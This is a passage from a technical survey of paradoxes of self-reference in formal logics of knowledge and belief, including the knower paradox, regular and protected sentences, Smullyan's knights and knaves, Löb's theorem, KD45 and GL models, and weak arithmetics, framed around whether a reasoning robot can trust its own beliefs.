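A language with a belief predicate can have the same safety if we limit the principles instead of the language. In 1988 Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proposed applying them only to sentences that a modal language could have expressed. To translate a modal sentence, we replace each □φ by K(⌜φ⌝), starting with the innermost box. Bolander defines the resulting class, the "regular" formulas, in three clauses:

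- An atomic formula without K is regular.
- Negations, conjunctions and generalisations ("for every x") of regular formulas are regular.
- If φ is regular, so is K(⌜φ⌝).

In a regular formula, K applies only to quoted formulas, never to variables. Des Rivières and Levesque proved that Robinson arithmetic is consistent with the principles from Montague's theorem, and also with those from Thomason's, when the schemas are restricted to regular sentences.

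The language still contains the knower sentence κ, because the diagonal lemma still holds. In full, κ is ∃y(Dg(⌜F(x)⌝, y) ∧ ¬K(y)), where F(x) means that the agent does not know the diagonalisation of x. κ is not regular, because K applies to the variable y. Montague's argument begins with □κ → κ, an instance that the restricted schema does not include.

Des Rivières and Levesque proved their theorem by translation from first-order modal logic, but we can also see why it holds by building a model in layers. Facts about numbers and blocks determine which sentences without K are true, and we let K apply to those. This determines the truth of the regular sentences in which K applies only to quoted sentences without K, and we let K apply to the true ones as well. Continuing in this way, we make K apply to exactly the true regular sentences. So K(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ is true for every regular φ, and all the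 principles of knowledge and belief follow. Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge* proves the theorem in this stronger form by turning the sentences of the language into a logic program.

In the layered model, κ is true but the agent does not know it, because K applies only to sentences in the regular class. This violates none of the principles, since none requires the agent to know κ. The agent also knows every regular truth, which is absurd as a description of a robot, but a consistency proof needs only some model of the principles, even an unrealistic one.

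Regular sentences can express more than propositional modal logic can. Bolander's paper uses a form of quotation that leaves gaps for objects, so that "there is a number x such that the agent knows that Mike's telephone number is x" is regular. So is "for every time x, if agent 2 believes that the train departs at x, then it does", which agent 1 might believe about agent 2. A robot could similarly say of itself, "for any blocks x and y, if I believe that x is on y, then x is on y". This single sentence expresses trust in infinitely many possible beliefs. However, it generalises over blocks while the quoted formula "x is on y" stays the same, and the robot cannot generalise over sentences in this way.

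### Larger classes of safe sentences

The sentence "The user believes that the system says only what it believes" is not regular, because it concerns every sentence the system might say. In 1998, Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus found a way to readmit such sentences. They added a predicate P, meant to pick out sentences, and allowed K to apply to variables limited by P. The user's belief becomes "for every x that P picks out, if the system says x, the system believes x". They called the larger class RPQ, for "regular formulas with propositional quantification", and proved that des Rivières and Levesque's theorem still holds for it.

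Bolander objects that Morreau and Kraus's theorem, as stated, is nearly trivial, because none of the axioms requires P to pick out anything. If P picks out nothing, "for every x that P picks out …" is automatically true, and the new result follows almost at once from the old one. Morreau and Kraus did not intend this, and P is not empty in the model they built. Bolander later proved the theorem again with a model in which P picks out exactly the regular sentences. In this model, the user's belief is that the system believes every *regular* sentence it says. This belief is not itself regular, so it does not apply to itself.

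To find out which further sentences are safe, Bolander draws a graph whose points are the sentences of the robot's language and whose arrows show which sentences depend on which. Arrows lead from a conjunction to its two parts, from ¬φ to φ, from a general sentence to each of its instances, and from K(⌜φ⌝) to φ. A sentence refers to itself if following arrows from it can lead back to it. For example, the sentence "I know that I know nothing about the striped block", called ψ, refers to itself. An arrow leads from ψ to "I know nothing about the striped block". One instance of that general sentence is "it is not the case that ψ is about the striped block and I know ψ". Arrows lead from this instance to "I know ψ", and from there to ψ.

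An endless path must use arrows from K(⌜φ⌝) to φ infinitely often, because every other arrow leads to a sentence with fewer connectives. If a graph has no endless path, we can settle truth values from the ends of the paths upwards, much as in the layered model. We can remove the arrow from K(⌜φ⌝) to φ if the principles do not apply to φ, since nothing then connects the two sentences. So we can show that a class of sentences is safe by removing these arrows for all sentences outside the class and checking that no endless path remains.

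Bolander first applies this method to "grounded" sentences, in which K may apply to a variable only inside quotation marks. One of his examples, about three software agents, is "Ole knows that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows." This sentence is grounded because the general claim about Bill and Sue appears only in the quoted part. The principles apply to the whole sentence but not to the general claim, which is not grounded on its own. Factivity therefore does not let us infer that the claim is true, and distribution does not let Ole apply it to a particular fact that Sue knows.

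Adding a single ungrounded sentence to the class creates a cycle in the graph, so Bolander looks for arrows that he can remove without loss. Suppose the robot reports its ignorance as "for every x, if x is a plain statement about the striped block, I do not know x". A plain statement is an atomic sentence without K, or the negation of one. This definition excludes both "the striped block is on the floor or it is not" and the report itself. Robinson arithmetic can prove that the report is not a plain statement, so the instance about the report is true whatever the robot knows. The arrow from that instance towards "I know this report" is therefore unnecessary, and removing it breaks the cycle.

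Bolander calls a sentence "protected" if K applies to a variable x only within parts of the form ∀x(α(x) → β(x)), where α(x) picks out a set of regular sentences. Every grounded sentence is also protected. His strongest theorem is that Robinson arithmetic is consistent with all the principles when they are applied to all protected sentences.

| Sentence | Regular | Grounded | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
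| I know that I do not know that the striped block is on the white one. | yes | yes | yes |
| Ole knows that Bill knows everything about cool jazz that Sue knows. | no | yes | yes |
| I know no plain statement about the striped block. | no | no | yes |
| No two of my regular beliefs contradict each other. | no | no | yes |
| No two of my beliefs contradict each other. | no | no | no |
| The knower sentence | no | no | no |

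Bolander's paper on logic programs extends the RPQ class to sentences in which K applies to an unlimited variable, provided that this part never stands under a negation. The extended class includes "I believe something that the user said" but not the knower sentence, because that sentence denies knowledge.

### General claims about one's own beliefs

Protected sentences let the robot partly answer its original question, since it can now state that all its regular beliefs are true. But this statement is not regular, and neither is any other belief the robot has about its beliefs in general, so the statement does not cover them. A designer could add a further class of sentences for claims about the protected ones, but those claims would not cover themselves either. "Everything I will ever conclude is true" has no such limit. It is not protected, and in propositional modal logic the robot cannot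 express it or its denial, "some belief of mine is false".

Bolander gives a practical reason for wanting such general claims. Ole sends Bill and Sue to search the internet for information about cool jazz. Their reports show that Bill has visited every site Sue has, so Ole concludes that Bill knows at least as much about the subject as Sue. Ole can then give Sue a new task and question only Bill. He reaches this conclusion without knowing any particular thing that either has learned, so no list of sentences of the form "Bill knows φ" could replace it.

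A designer who prefers operators could add a new one for "knows at least as much as", but Bolander replies that each new relation would need another operator. He agrees with John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, that agents should be able to introduce new attitudes as easily as new predicates. With a knowledge predicate, "φ is common knowledge in the group" needs no new symbol. It means that the agents know every sentence formed by putting any number of "agent 1 knows that", "agent 2 knows that" and so on in front of φ. The common-knowledge sentence is protected exactly when φ is regular.

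General claims about one's own beliefs can be awkward even when they are not paradoxical. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, imagines an agent with exactly two beliefs. The claim "I have only two beliefs" is true until the agent believes it, which gives the agent a third belief. "I have at least two beliefs" would stay true if the agent believed it. So before an agent adopts a general claim about its beliefs, it has to consider how adopting the claim would change them.

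### Operators combined with a truth predicate

A modal language can regain general claims if we keep □ as an operator and add names of sentences and a truth predicate. "Whatever I know is true" becomes ∀x(□True(x) → True(x)). By Tarski's theorem, True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ cannot hold for every φ, but there are weaker, consistent theories of truth. Perlis uses one based on ideas of Paul Gilmore and Saul Kripke, which replaces each "it is not true that A" in φ with "not-A is true" before asserting the equivalence. Sentences with no "not" directly before "true" keep the ordinary equivalence.

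This theory of truth is consistent even when the language can describe substitution, and S5 is consistent too. Perlis proved that the two together are inconsistent. Substitution gives a sentence R that is the same as ¬□True(⌜R⌝), which means "I do not know that R is true".

| Step | Theorem | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True(⌜R⌝) ↔ R | The theory of truth, since □ separates "not" from "true" in R |
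| 2 | □True(⌜R⌝) ↔ □R | Necessitation and distribution, step 1 |
| 3 | R ↔ ¬□R | Step 2 and the definition of R |

R is a knower sentence even though □ is an operator throughout, so Montague's argument gives a contradiction. A referee pointed out to Perlis that the proof never uses negative introspection, so the result holds for every modal logic with factivity, distribution and necessitation, including S4.

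□True(x) works as a knowledge predicate, built from an operator and a truth predicate. We needed this combination to state the agent's general self-trust, "whatever I know is true", and it also lets the agent form the knower sentence.

Perlis has a second theorem that does not use quotation. People often discuss altered versions of a remark, for example when they say they would have understood "John is here" but did not understand "Mr Smith is here". Perlis thinks any language for common-sense reasoning must be able to describe such substitutions. He considers an operator Sub(A, B, C), where A, B and C are formulas. Sub(A, B, C) is equivalent to the result of substituting B for every occurrence of C in A except the last.

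Let N be the formula ¬Sub(p, p, p), and let S be Sub(N, N, p). Then S is equivalent to the formula we get by replacing every p in N except the last with N. That formula is ¬Sub(N, N, p), which is ¬S. So S ↔ ¬S, and every modal theory with this operator is inconsistent.

This theorem is more general than the one about R, but it is weaker evidence against treating belief as an operator. Its proof uses no principle of knowledge or belief, and would also work in a language without □. Sub both describes a formula and asserts it, so it functions as an unrestricted truth predicate, which Tarski had already ruled out. It also depends on how often p is written in a formula, so it in effect treats its arguments as quotations. In the theorem about R, by contrast, the logic of knowledge and the theory of truth are each consistent, and the contradiction arises only when we combine them.

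### Quantifying over propositions

An operator language can also generalise without naming any sentences, if it has variables that take the place of whole sentences. "Whatever I believe is so" is then written ∀p(□p → p). In a possible-worlds model, we can let p range over all sets of worlds, each set being the worlds where some proposition is true. The general claim then holds at every world that is accessible from itself, so S4 and S5 remain consistent when we add general self-trust as this single sentence.

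The denial of general self-trust, "some belief of mine is false", becomes ∃p(□p ∧ ¬p). Call it F, and suppose an agent believes F. If F were false, the agent would have a false belief, namely F, which would make F true. So F is true, and it follows by pure logic that any agent that believes F has a false belief other than F.

Arthur Prior published results of this kind in 1961. The argument assumes nothing about □, not even distribution, and uses no quotation or arithmetic. Its conclusion is not a contradiction, but it is hard to accept. Suppose a robot has made no mistakes and comes to believe that it has made one. The logic implies that this cannot happen, although nothing in the robot's design seems to prevent it. Tucker, in *Propositions and Paradoxes*, thinks philosophers have badly neglected most paradoxes about attitudes to propositions. He compares three kinds of solution: allowing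 some sentences to be neither true nor false, restricting the quantifiers over propositions, and restricting which beliefs and desires one can have.

Grim goes further in *Operators in the paradox of the knower* (1993), where he argues that replacing predicates by operators is not enough to escape the knower paradox. We can see how an operator version might arise by adding an operator D, where Dp means "p is what is written on the board". Suppose that someone has written on the board that the agent knows nothing that is written there:

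κ = ∀p(Dp → ¬□p)

If κ is the only thing written on the board, then κ is true exactly when the agent does not know κ. If the theory proves that κ is the only thing written there, as it might if a code number replaced the board, then κ ↔ ¬□κ is a theorem, and Montague's four steps lead to a contradiction. Putnam's advice to treat □ as a connective like "not" does not prevent this, because both □ and D already apply only to sentences, never to names.

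A defender of operators can reply that the argument only disproves the assumption that the writing on the board means what it seems to mean. In possible-worlds models with a reflexive relation, no operator D can pick out κ alone at every world. But it is strange for a logic of knowledge to determine what someone has written on a board. The defender could instead restrict the quantifier so that p does not range over propositions that themselves quantify over all propositions. This removes the instance about κ, and with it the paradox. But ∀p(□p → p) then no longer covers itself either, so the agent has the same partial self-trust that it had with protected sentences.

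### Translation or concealment

On one reading of this evidence, it is correct to restrict the schema to regular sentences. When modal logicians adopted □φ → φ, φ stood for formulas of their own language, which contains no knower sentence. A predicate schema that covers every sentence is much stronger than their axiom, and Montague's contradiction comes from the extra instances. The restricted schema is then the faithful translation of the axiom, and des Rivières and Levesque's theorem shows that the translation is consistent if the modal original is.

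Perlis reads this the opposite way in a reply to des Rivières and Levesque. He thinks that axioms need an intuitive picture to justify them, beyond the wish to avoid inconsistency. Any picture that justifies the modal axiom should also justify the full predicate version, unless it includes a reason to restrict the axiom. We accept that known sentences are true because of what knowledge is, and that reason applies to κ too. On this reading, a modal language hides the problem by leaving out the sentences that would reveal it.

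Bolander's graphs partly meet this demand. In the layered model, "the agent knows φ" gets its truth value from φ, and the regular sentences are those for which this process ends. It never ends for κ, which is a reason to treat κ differently besides the contradiction itself. This reason is less convincing for "no two of my beliefs contradict each other". That sentence is also outside the protected class, but it seems clear, and a designer would want it to be true.

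Bolander later changed his approach. In *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says that he now prefers modal operators, partly because reasoning with them often takes less computation. He adds that they avoid the paradoxes only because a language that uses them cannot express self-referential sentences, but he suspects that agents can do without such sentences. Children learn to reason about what someone else knows at about four, and about what someone knows about another person's knowledge at seven or eight. Adults seldom go more than one level further. Human reasoning about minds thus seems to come in layers, like reasoning in modal logic.

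These findings concern how deeply people nest one attitude inside another, not whether they can generalise. "Some of my beliefs are false" has only one level of belief, and adults say such things easily. Bolander acknowledges that most of the examples in his thesis quantify over beliefs, and that he gave this up when he moved to propositional modal logic because he had become more interested in how knowledge changes. S4 is enough for a robot that only needs to trust its beliefs about particular blocks, but it cannot express the question of whether everything the robot will ever conclude is true.

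## Self-referential beliefs that come from other agents

A robot that reasons in propositional S4 or KD45 cannot build a knower sentence, because it has no names for its own sentences. But it can learn facts that depend on what it believes. Suppose the white block is on the floor, and a machine will lift it if the robot ever concludes that the block will stay there for good. Let p be "the white block will stay on the floor for good". If nothing else can move the block, p is true exactly when the robot never believes p. A robot that reads the machine's manual therefore believes p ↔ ¬□p, although p is an ordinary statement about a block that contains neither quotation marks nor □.

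### The island of knights and knaves

In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan produces such equivalences with a single statement. A reasoner visits an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. Let k be "this native is a knight". If the native states q, then k ↔ q is true, because either he is a knight and q is true, or he is a knave and q is false. A reasoner who hears the statement and believes the rules of the island therefore believes k ↔ q, even if he has no opinion about whether the native is a knight.

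The native now tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor comes to believe k ↔ ¬□k, where □k means that he believes k now or will at some time. This makes k a knower sentence.

Suppose the visitor is a reasoner of type 4 who believes that he is consistent. He comes to believe each line of the table.

| Line | Belief | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | k ↔ ¬□k | The native's remark and the rules of the island |
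| 2 | □k → □¬□k | He believes that k implies ¬□k, and that his beliefs are closed under modus ponens |
| 3 | □k → □□k | Positive introspection |
| 4 | □k → □⊥ | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ¬□⊥ | Belief in his own consistency |
| 6 | ¬□k | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | k | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | □k | He believes k, so he believes that he believes it |
| 9 | ⊥ | Lines 6 and 8 |

Line 1 is not a theorem of logic, so the rule of necessitation does not apply to it. The visitor can still reason about his belief in it, because a reasoner of type 4 believes □χ whenever he believes χ, wherever χ came from.

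Up to line 4 he has only noticed that believing k would make him inconsistent, which does him no harm. The harm comes at line 5, and he can foresee it because a reasoner of type 4 can work through the whole argument about himself.

Without line 5 he can remain consistent, but he may never make up his mind about the native. If he believed k, he would believe both □k and ¬□k. If he believed ¬k, he would believe □k, and if he is stable, meaning that he believes p whenever he believes that he believes p, he would then believe k as well. So a consistent, stable visitor never believes either k or ¬k. *Forever Undecided* takes its title from this predicament. If the rules hold, the native is a knight, but the visitor cannot work this out.

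Reasoners with less insight into themselves also run into problems. Smullyan calls a reasoner "peculiar" if, for some p, he believes p and also believes that he does not believe p. (The agent at world 1 of the infinite chain was peculiar.) A reasoner of type 1\* follows propositional logic and also believes □p → □q whenever he believes p → q. The native's remark affects each kind of visitor as follows.

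| Visitor | What he believes about himself | What happens to him |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Everything he believes is true | He becomes peculiar |
| Type 1\* | He will never be peculiar | He becomes peculiar |
| Type 3 | He will never be peculiar | He becomes inconsistent |
| Type 4 | He will always be consistent | He becomes inconsistent |

The visitor of type 1 needs no introspection, because he reasons as in the first four lines of Thomason's derivation.

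With a small change to the remark, the argument does not even need self-trust. Suppose the native says, "You will never *correctly* believe that I am a knight", so that k ↔ ¬(k ∧ □k). If k were false, the right-hand side would be true, so the equivalence implies k. A visitor who believes the rules and follows propositional logic therefore believes k. If the rules hold, he is right, but then the native's statement is false and the native is a knave, which contradicts k. Smullyan concludes that no native can make this statement to such a visitor if the rules hold. Since a native could still say the words, either the rules are false or the visitor does not believe them.

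Smullyan advises visitors not to believe the rules. This solution isn't available in Peano arithmetic, where the diagonal lemma makes the equivalence κ ↔ ¬□κ a theorem. A robot that gets its knower sentence from a native or a manual can reject it, but the robot may have excellent evidence that the native or the manual is right.

### A cure that works if you believe in it

Smullyan tells Löb's theorem as a story about a man with rheumatism who visits an island with mineral baths. His doctor tells him that the cure is largely psychological, so if he believes it will work, it will. Let C be "the cure will work". The man trusts his doctor and believes □C → C, but he has no evidence that he will ever believe C. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

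The visitor now believes k ↔ (□k → C), which makes k a Löb sentence for C. Since he also believes □C → C, he concludes by Löb's proof that the native is a knight, and then that the cure will work.

If the doctor is right, the visitor's belief makes itself true and the native turns out to be a knight. The visitor can reason the same way when C is "the white block is on the floor" and his trust in his own reasoning replaces the doctor's advice. But if the block is somewhere else, the native's statement was false and the native is a knave, so the visitor is wrong about both the block and the native.

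A less direct statement has the same effect. If the native says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then you will believe that the cure will work", a visitor of type 4 who trusts his doctor again concludes C.

One native provides a Löb sentence for only one proposition. On what Smullyan calls Löb's Island, each visitor meets, for every proposition p, a native who tells him that if he ever believes that native is a knight, then p is true. A visitor who believes the rules of the island therefore has a Löb sentence for every proposition, just as the diagonal lemma would give him, and if he is of type 4, Löb's theorem applies to him in full. Henkin's question arises when a native says, "You will believe that I am a knight." That remark alone does not settle whether he is a knight. But a second native says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then so is he." The visitor can use this Löb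 sentence to conclude that the first native is a knight, and he is right because his belief makes the first native's remark true.

### A true report that KD45 cannot accept

In standard epistemic logic, the agent believes that it is consistent, because ¬□⊥ is a theorem of KD45 and necessitation gives □¬□⊥. It also meets the conditions for the nine-line argument. If it accepted the native's report, it would become inconsistent, which axiom D forbids. So ¬□(k ↔ ¬□k) must be a theorem of KD45.

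We can also prove this with possible worlds, using a lemma from Yamada's *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026). In a KD45 model, if v is accessible from w, every sentence of the form □χ has the same truth value at w and v. Suppose the agent at w believes k ↔ ¬□k, which means the equivalence is true at every world accessible from w. There are two cases.

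- If □k is true at w, then k and □k are both true at every accessible world. The equivalence is then false at those worlds, and at least one such world exists.
- If □k is false at w, it is false at every accessible world. By the equivalence, k is true at all of them, which makes □k true at w.

Both cases are contradictory, so no KD45 agent believes k ↔ ¬□k, but the equivalence can still be true. One example has two worlds, each accessible from itself and from the other, with k true at one and false at the other. □k is false at both worlds, so k ↔ ¬□k is true at the world where the native is a knight. The agent has no false beliefs, but it considers it possible that a knave has told the truth.

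A defender of KD45 can compare the native's report to harmless truths that a particular person cannot know, such as "I am a poet but I do not know it". Chow gives the example "It is raining but John Doe does not know that it is raining." These are called Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Chow notes that the surprise exam announcement becomes a Moore sentence if the week has only one day: "There will be an exam tomorrow but you do not know that." Yamada proves that in KD45 a sentence φ is impossible to believe exactly when φ is equivalent to "φ, and the agent does not believe φ". The native's report therefore has the general form of a Moore sentence, and few people would say that logic conceals a problem by making it impossible for John Doe to know the sentence about him and the rain.

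John Doe, however, can keep the useful half of what he hears. He can believe that it is raining, though believing this makes the other half false. The visitor can likewise believe k → ¬□k, which follows from the rule that knights tell the truth, and remain undecided about the native. But if he believes ¬□k → k, which follows from the rule that knaves lie, he must also believe k, because if he did not, he would be aware of that and would infer k. And if he believes k, he must give up the rule about knights. So every KD45 visitor doubts or rejects one of the rules, even if he has tested both on every other native and never found an exception.

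KD45 therefore hides the obstacle more than it removes it. No argument about knights can make the logic inconsistent, but it stays consistent by excluding every agent that has accepted the report. As a result, it doesn't help a designer decide what the robot should do after reading the machine's manual. The agent cannot prove a knower sentence without quotation, and the difficulty now concerns what it can learn.

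An agent whose beliefs obey GL can accept the report. Take worlds 0, 1 and 2, where the worlds accessible from each are those with lower numbers, and let k be false only at world 0. The equivalence k ↔ ¬□k is true at all three worlds, so the agent at world 2 believes it. This agent is consistent and undecided about the native, but it does not believe in its own consistency, because it considers world 0 possible, and at world 0 it believes everything. An agent that meets Löb's conditions can trust its own consistency or accept the native's report, but doing both makes it inconsistent.

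### Beliefs with dates

One might reply that the visitor's beliefs change as he reasons, so he can without contradiction believe "I don't believe k" at one moment and "I believe k" later. Perlis distinguishes static theories of belief, which describe an agent's beliefs as one fixed set, from dynamic theories, which describe how they change. The account of the visitor so far has been static.

The reply works if the native says, "You do not believe *at this moment* that I am a knight." If the native says this at noon, the visitor can remember a minute later that he had no opinion at noon. He concludes that the statement was true and the native is a knight. His new belief does not make the statement false, because the statement was only about noon.

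Dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how announcements change knowledge, describes the same process. When an agent hears a truthful announcement, we delete every world at which the announced sentence was false. In the two-world model, announcing k ↔ ¬□k deletes the world where k is false. In the world that remains, the agent knows k, so the equivalence is now false. Yamada, using a result by Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard, shows that the sentences an S5 agent cannot believe are exactly those that always become false if we announce them enough times. An agent can therefore learn from such a sentence without believing it in its original form.

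Dates do not help with "You will *never* believe that I am a knight." If the visitor ever concludes k, the native's statement was already false at noon, so the visitor cannot treat it as something that used to be true. The set of everything he will ever believe does not change from minute to minute, so a static theory describes it correctly. The robot's question about whether everything it will *ever* conclude is true concerns the same kind of set.

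A dynamic theory gives the visitor two other ways to avoid being left with inconsistent beliefs. He can stop thinking before he reaches k, and if he never resumes, the native was right. Smullyan's extreme case is a native who points at a corpse and says, "You will never know that I'm a knight." The visitor can also reach the contradiction and then begin to doubt the rules of the island, as Smullyan expects he and his readers would. He does not accept the report and go on reasoning from it in either case.

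The surprise exam paradox does not depend on the passage of time. Chow describes a version by Roy Sorensen in which five students, Art, Bob, Carl, Don and Eric, stand in a line so that each sees only the backs of those before him in the alphabet. The teacher puts a gold star on one student's back and silver stars on the others. She announces that the student with the gold star must take an exam and will not know he has it until they break formation. Eric cannot have the gold star, because he would see four silver ones and know. The students then rule out Don by the same reasoning, and so on down the line. The students take the place of the days, so nobody has to remember anything from one day to the next.

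### Two players with no beliefs about themselves

A designer might go further and forbid a robot all beliefs about its own beliefs. If there are two robots, beliefs can still refer back to themselves by way of the other robot. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, consider two players and the following description:

> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

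A player's assumption is their strongest belief, one that implies all their others. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe his assumption is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is right, so she does not believe it is wrong. If she does not, then what she thinks he assumes is wrong, so she does believe it is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so Ann and Bob cannot have these beliefs.

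To make this precise, Brandenburger and Keisler give each player a set of states. In each state, a player considers some of the other player's states possible. Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it is true in all the states she considers possible. She *assumes* it if the states she considers possible are exactly the states in which it is true. Brandenburger and Keisler replace "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" with a statement D, which is true in a state x of Ann's if Bob does not consider x possible in any of the states that Ann, in x, considers possible for him.

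Suppose that in state x Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then in every state she considers possible for Bob, he considers possible exactly the states where D is true. If D is true in x, he considers x possible in any such state, which contradicts D. If D is false in x, he considers x possible in at least one of those states, so D must be true in x.

This theorem shows that every model of Ann's and Bob's beliefs has a "hole", a statement about one player that is true in some state but that the other player never assumes. The players could formulate this statement in the same logic we use to describe them. As with the visitor in KD45, the players stay consistent because some beliefs are unavailable to them. The proof uses no introspection, since it doesn't involve what Ann believes about herself. Yamada points out that it requires only that each player considers something possible, whereas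 proving that a Moore sentence can't be believed also requires positive introspection.

The result depends heavily on "assumes" meaning "holds as a strongest belief". Brandenburger and Keisler construct models in which, for every statement that is true in some state of one player, the other player has a state that believes it. They also show that a model can let Ann assume every possible statement about Bob if Bob doesn't need the same ability. A robot needs beliefs about other robots much more often than it needs strongest beliefs, so this paradox threatens it less than the native's remark does.

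Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, found the pattern of Lawvere's theorem in this argument. Let q(x) mean that in state x Ann considers possible some state of Bob's in which he considers x possible. Suppose that in a particular state a she believes that Bob assumes a property p, and considers at least one of his states possible. Then p(a) and q(a) are equivalent:

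- If p(a) is true, Bob considers a possible in every state Ann considers possible for him, since he considers possible all states with property p. So q(a) is true.
- If q(a) is true, Bob considers a possible in one of those states, where he considers possible only states with property p. So p(a) is true.

Take any operation O on statements and let p(x) be O(q(x)). If Ann has a state a that fits this p, then q(a) ↔ O(q(a)), so q(a) is a fixed point of O. Negation has no fixed point, so taking O to be negation gives the paradox. Ann's state is related to itself through Bob's, whereas in the diagonal lemma a formula applies to its own name. Abramsky and Zvesper extend the argument to chains of any length, in which Ann believes that Carl believes that Dora believes that Bob assumes something.

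### Common knowledge is a fixed point of a harmless kind

Ahrenbach argues that epistemic logicians cannot dismiss self-reference as an oddity, because they use it themselves. Game theorists rely on common knowledge, in which everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Logicians often write this as Cφ and add it to S5 with an axiom that has the form of a fixed point:

Cφ ↔ (φ ∧ everyone knows Cφ)

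Ahrenbach calls this "a straightforwardly reflective sentence". If every fixed point led to Löb's theorem, S5 with common knowledge would be inconsistent.

It is consistent because of where Cφ appears on the right-hand side. If we write the equation as x ↔ (φ ∧ everyone knows x), making x true at more worlds never makes the right-hand side false where it was true. Logicians call such an equation positive in x. By the Tarski–Knaster theorem, which Abramsky and Zvesper cite, such an equation always has a solution. We can find one here by starting with x true at every world, working out where the right-hand side is true, making x true at just those worlds, and repeating. Worlds that drop out never return, and those that survive every round are the worlds where φ is true, everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on.

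In the knower equation, x ↔ ¬□x, making x true at more worlds can only make the right-hand side true at fewer. If we try the same procedure on a single world that is accessible from itself, x alternates between true and false forever. The Löb equation, x ↔ (□x → φ), also makes x alternate when φ is false, because x is in the "if" part of the conditional. The table shows which values of x solve each equation at this world when φ is false.

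| Equation | Positive in x | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge: x ↔ (φ ∧ everyone knows x) | yes | x false |
| Henkin's: x ↔ □x | yes | x true, and also x false |
| Knower: x ↔ ¬□x | no | none |
| Löb's: x ↔ (□x → φ) | no | none |

An equation that is not positive is not guaranteed a solution, but it can have solutions in some models, as the knower equation did on the infinite chain. A positive equation may have several solutions. For example, if every agent is consistent, an x that is false at every world also solves the equation for common knowledge. Logicians therefore define common knowledge as the solution that is true at the most worlds.

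Negation matters in the same way for Ann and Bob. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that a language with "and", "or", "all", "some", belief and assumption, but without "not", has models without holes. Abramsky and Zvesper explain that this is because every operation definable in a positive language has a fixed point.

A logic can therefore contain common knowledge and still have no Löb sentences, so common knowledge does not support Ahrenbach's claim that S5 must face Löb's theorem. His other argument, that people plainly understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", does not depend on common knowledge. The native's remark is better evidence than either argument, since it gives the visitor a fixed point that is not positive, in a language with no self-referential sentences.

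The remark also limits what can be common knowledge in a group. Suppose Ann and Bob are both S5 agents, and a native tells Bob in front of Ann, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Ann can accept the equivalence "the native is a knight if and only if Bob never believes that he is," but Bob cannot. The equivalence can therefore never be common knowledge between them, even if it is true and they both heard the native.

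## Theories with weak arithmetic and restricted classes of sentences

A native's remark can give an agent a knower sentence even if the agent knows no arithmetic. But most robots need some arithmetic, if only to count blocks and measure distances, so a designer may ask how much a robot can have before it meets the obstacle. Some theories of numbers cannot describe proofs. Others can describe their own proofs and still prove their own consistency. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

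### Arithmetic that cannot describe proofs

Presburger arithmetic, which Mojżesz Presburger introduced in 1929, covers the whole numbers with addition and induction but without multiplication. It is complete, meaning that it proves either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ in its language. A complete theory whose axioms a computer can list is also decidable, because the computer can go through the proofs until it finds one of φ or of ¬φ. Robinson arithmetic and the theory of concatenation are essentially undecidable, so no consistent, decidable theory can interpret either of them.

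Any set of numbers defined by a Presburger formula repeats with a fixed period from some number on, as the even numbers do. In Smullyan's numbering of strings, the strings that contain only the letter a have the codes 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The gaps between these codes keep growing, so the set never becomes periodic. Under that numbering, Presburger arithmetic therefore cannot express "this string contains no b", let alone "this string is a proof".

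Büchi arithmetic has addition and a function that gives the largest power of 2 dividing a number, and it is still decidable. Its formulas express exactly the properties that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, can check by reading numbers digit by digit. Such a machine can check that a string contains no letter b, but not that it consists of a shorter string written twice, because it would have to store a first half of any length. The theory is also decidable if we use the function for powers of 3 instead, but with both functions we can define multiplication, and the diagonal lemma holds again.

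A theory can include multiplication and still lack the diagonal lemma. The theory of real closed fields, which Tarski proved complete and decidable, covers addition, multiplication and order for the real numbers. Each formula with one free variable defines a set made up of finitely many points and intervals. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no formula defines them, and without them we cannot code strings in the usual way. Tarski's axioms for geometry translate into this theory and back, so a robot can have all of elementary geometry without any sentences about its own proofs.

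We can give Presburger arithmetic a provability predicate in a contrived way. Because the theory is decidable, we can number its sentences so that theorems get even numbers and all other sentences get odd ones. We write □φ for "the number of φ is even", which is true exactly when φ is a theorem. If φ is a theorem, the theory proves φ and therefore proves □φ → φ. If φ is not a theorem, its number is odd, so the theory proves ¬□φ and therefore proves □φ → φ.

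With this numbering, Presburger arithmetic proves □φ ↔ φ for every φ, so it proves every instance of self-trust, and every instance is true. Tarski's theorem does not rule this out, because the theory cannot describe substitution under this numbering and has no knower sentence. But a robot could not use the predicate "is even" to reason about how it reaches its conclusions, because we worked out which sentences are provable when we chose the numbers.

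### Consistency as an axiom

The logician Dan Willard has published theories since 1993 that can describe their own proofs and still prove their own consistency. Each theory has an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one. Adding such an axiom to Peano arithmetic produces an inconsistent theory, so Willard weakened the arithmetic until the axiom could be added without causing a contradiction.

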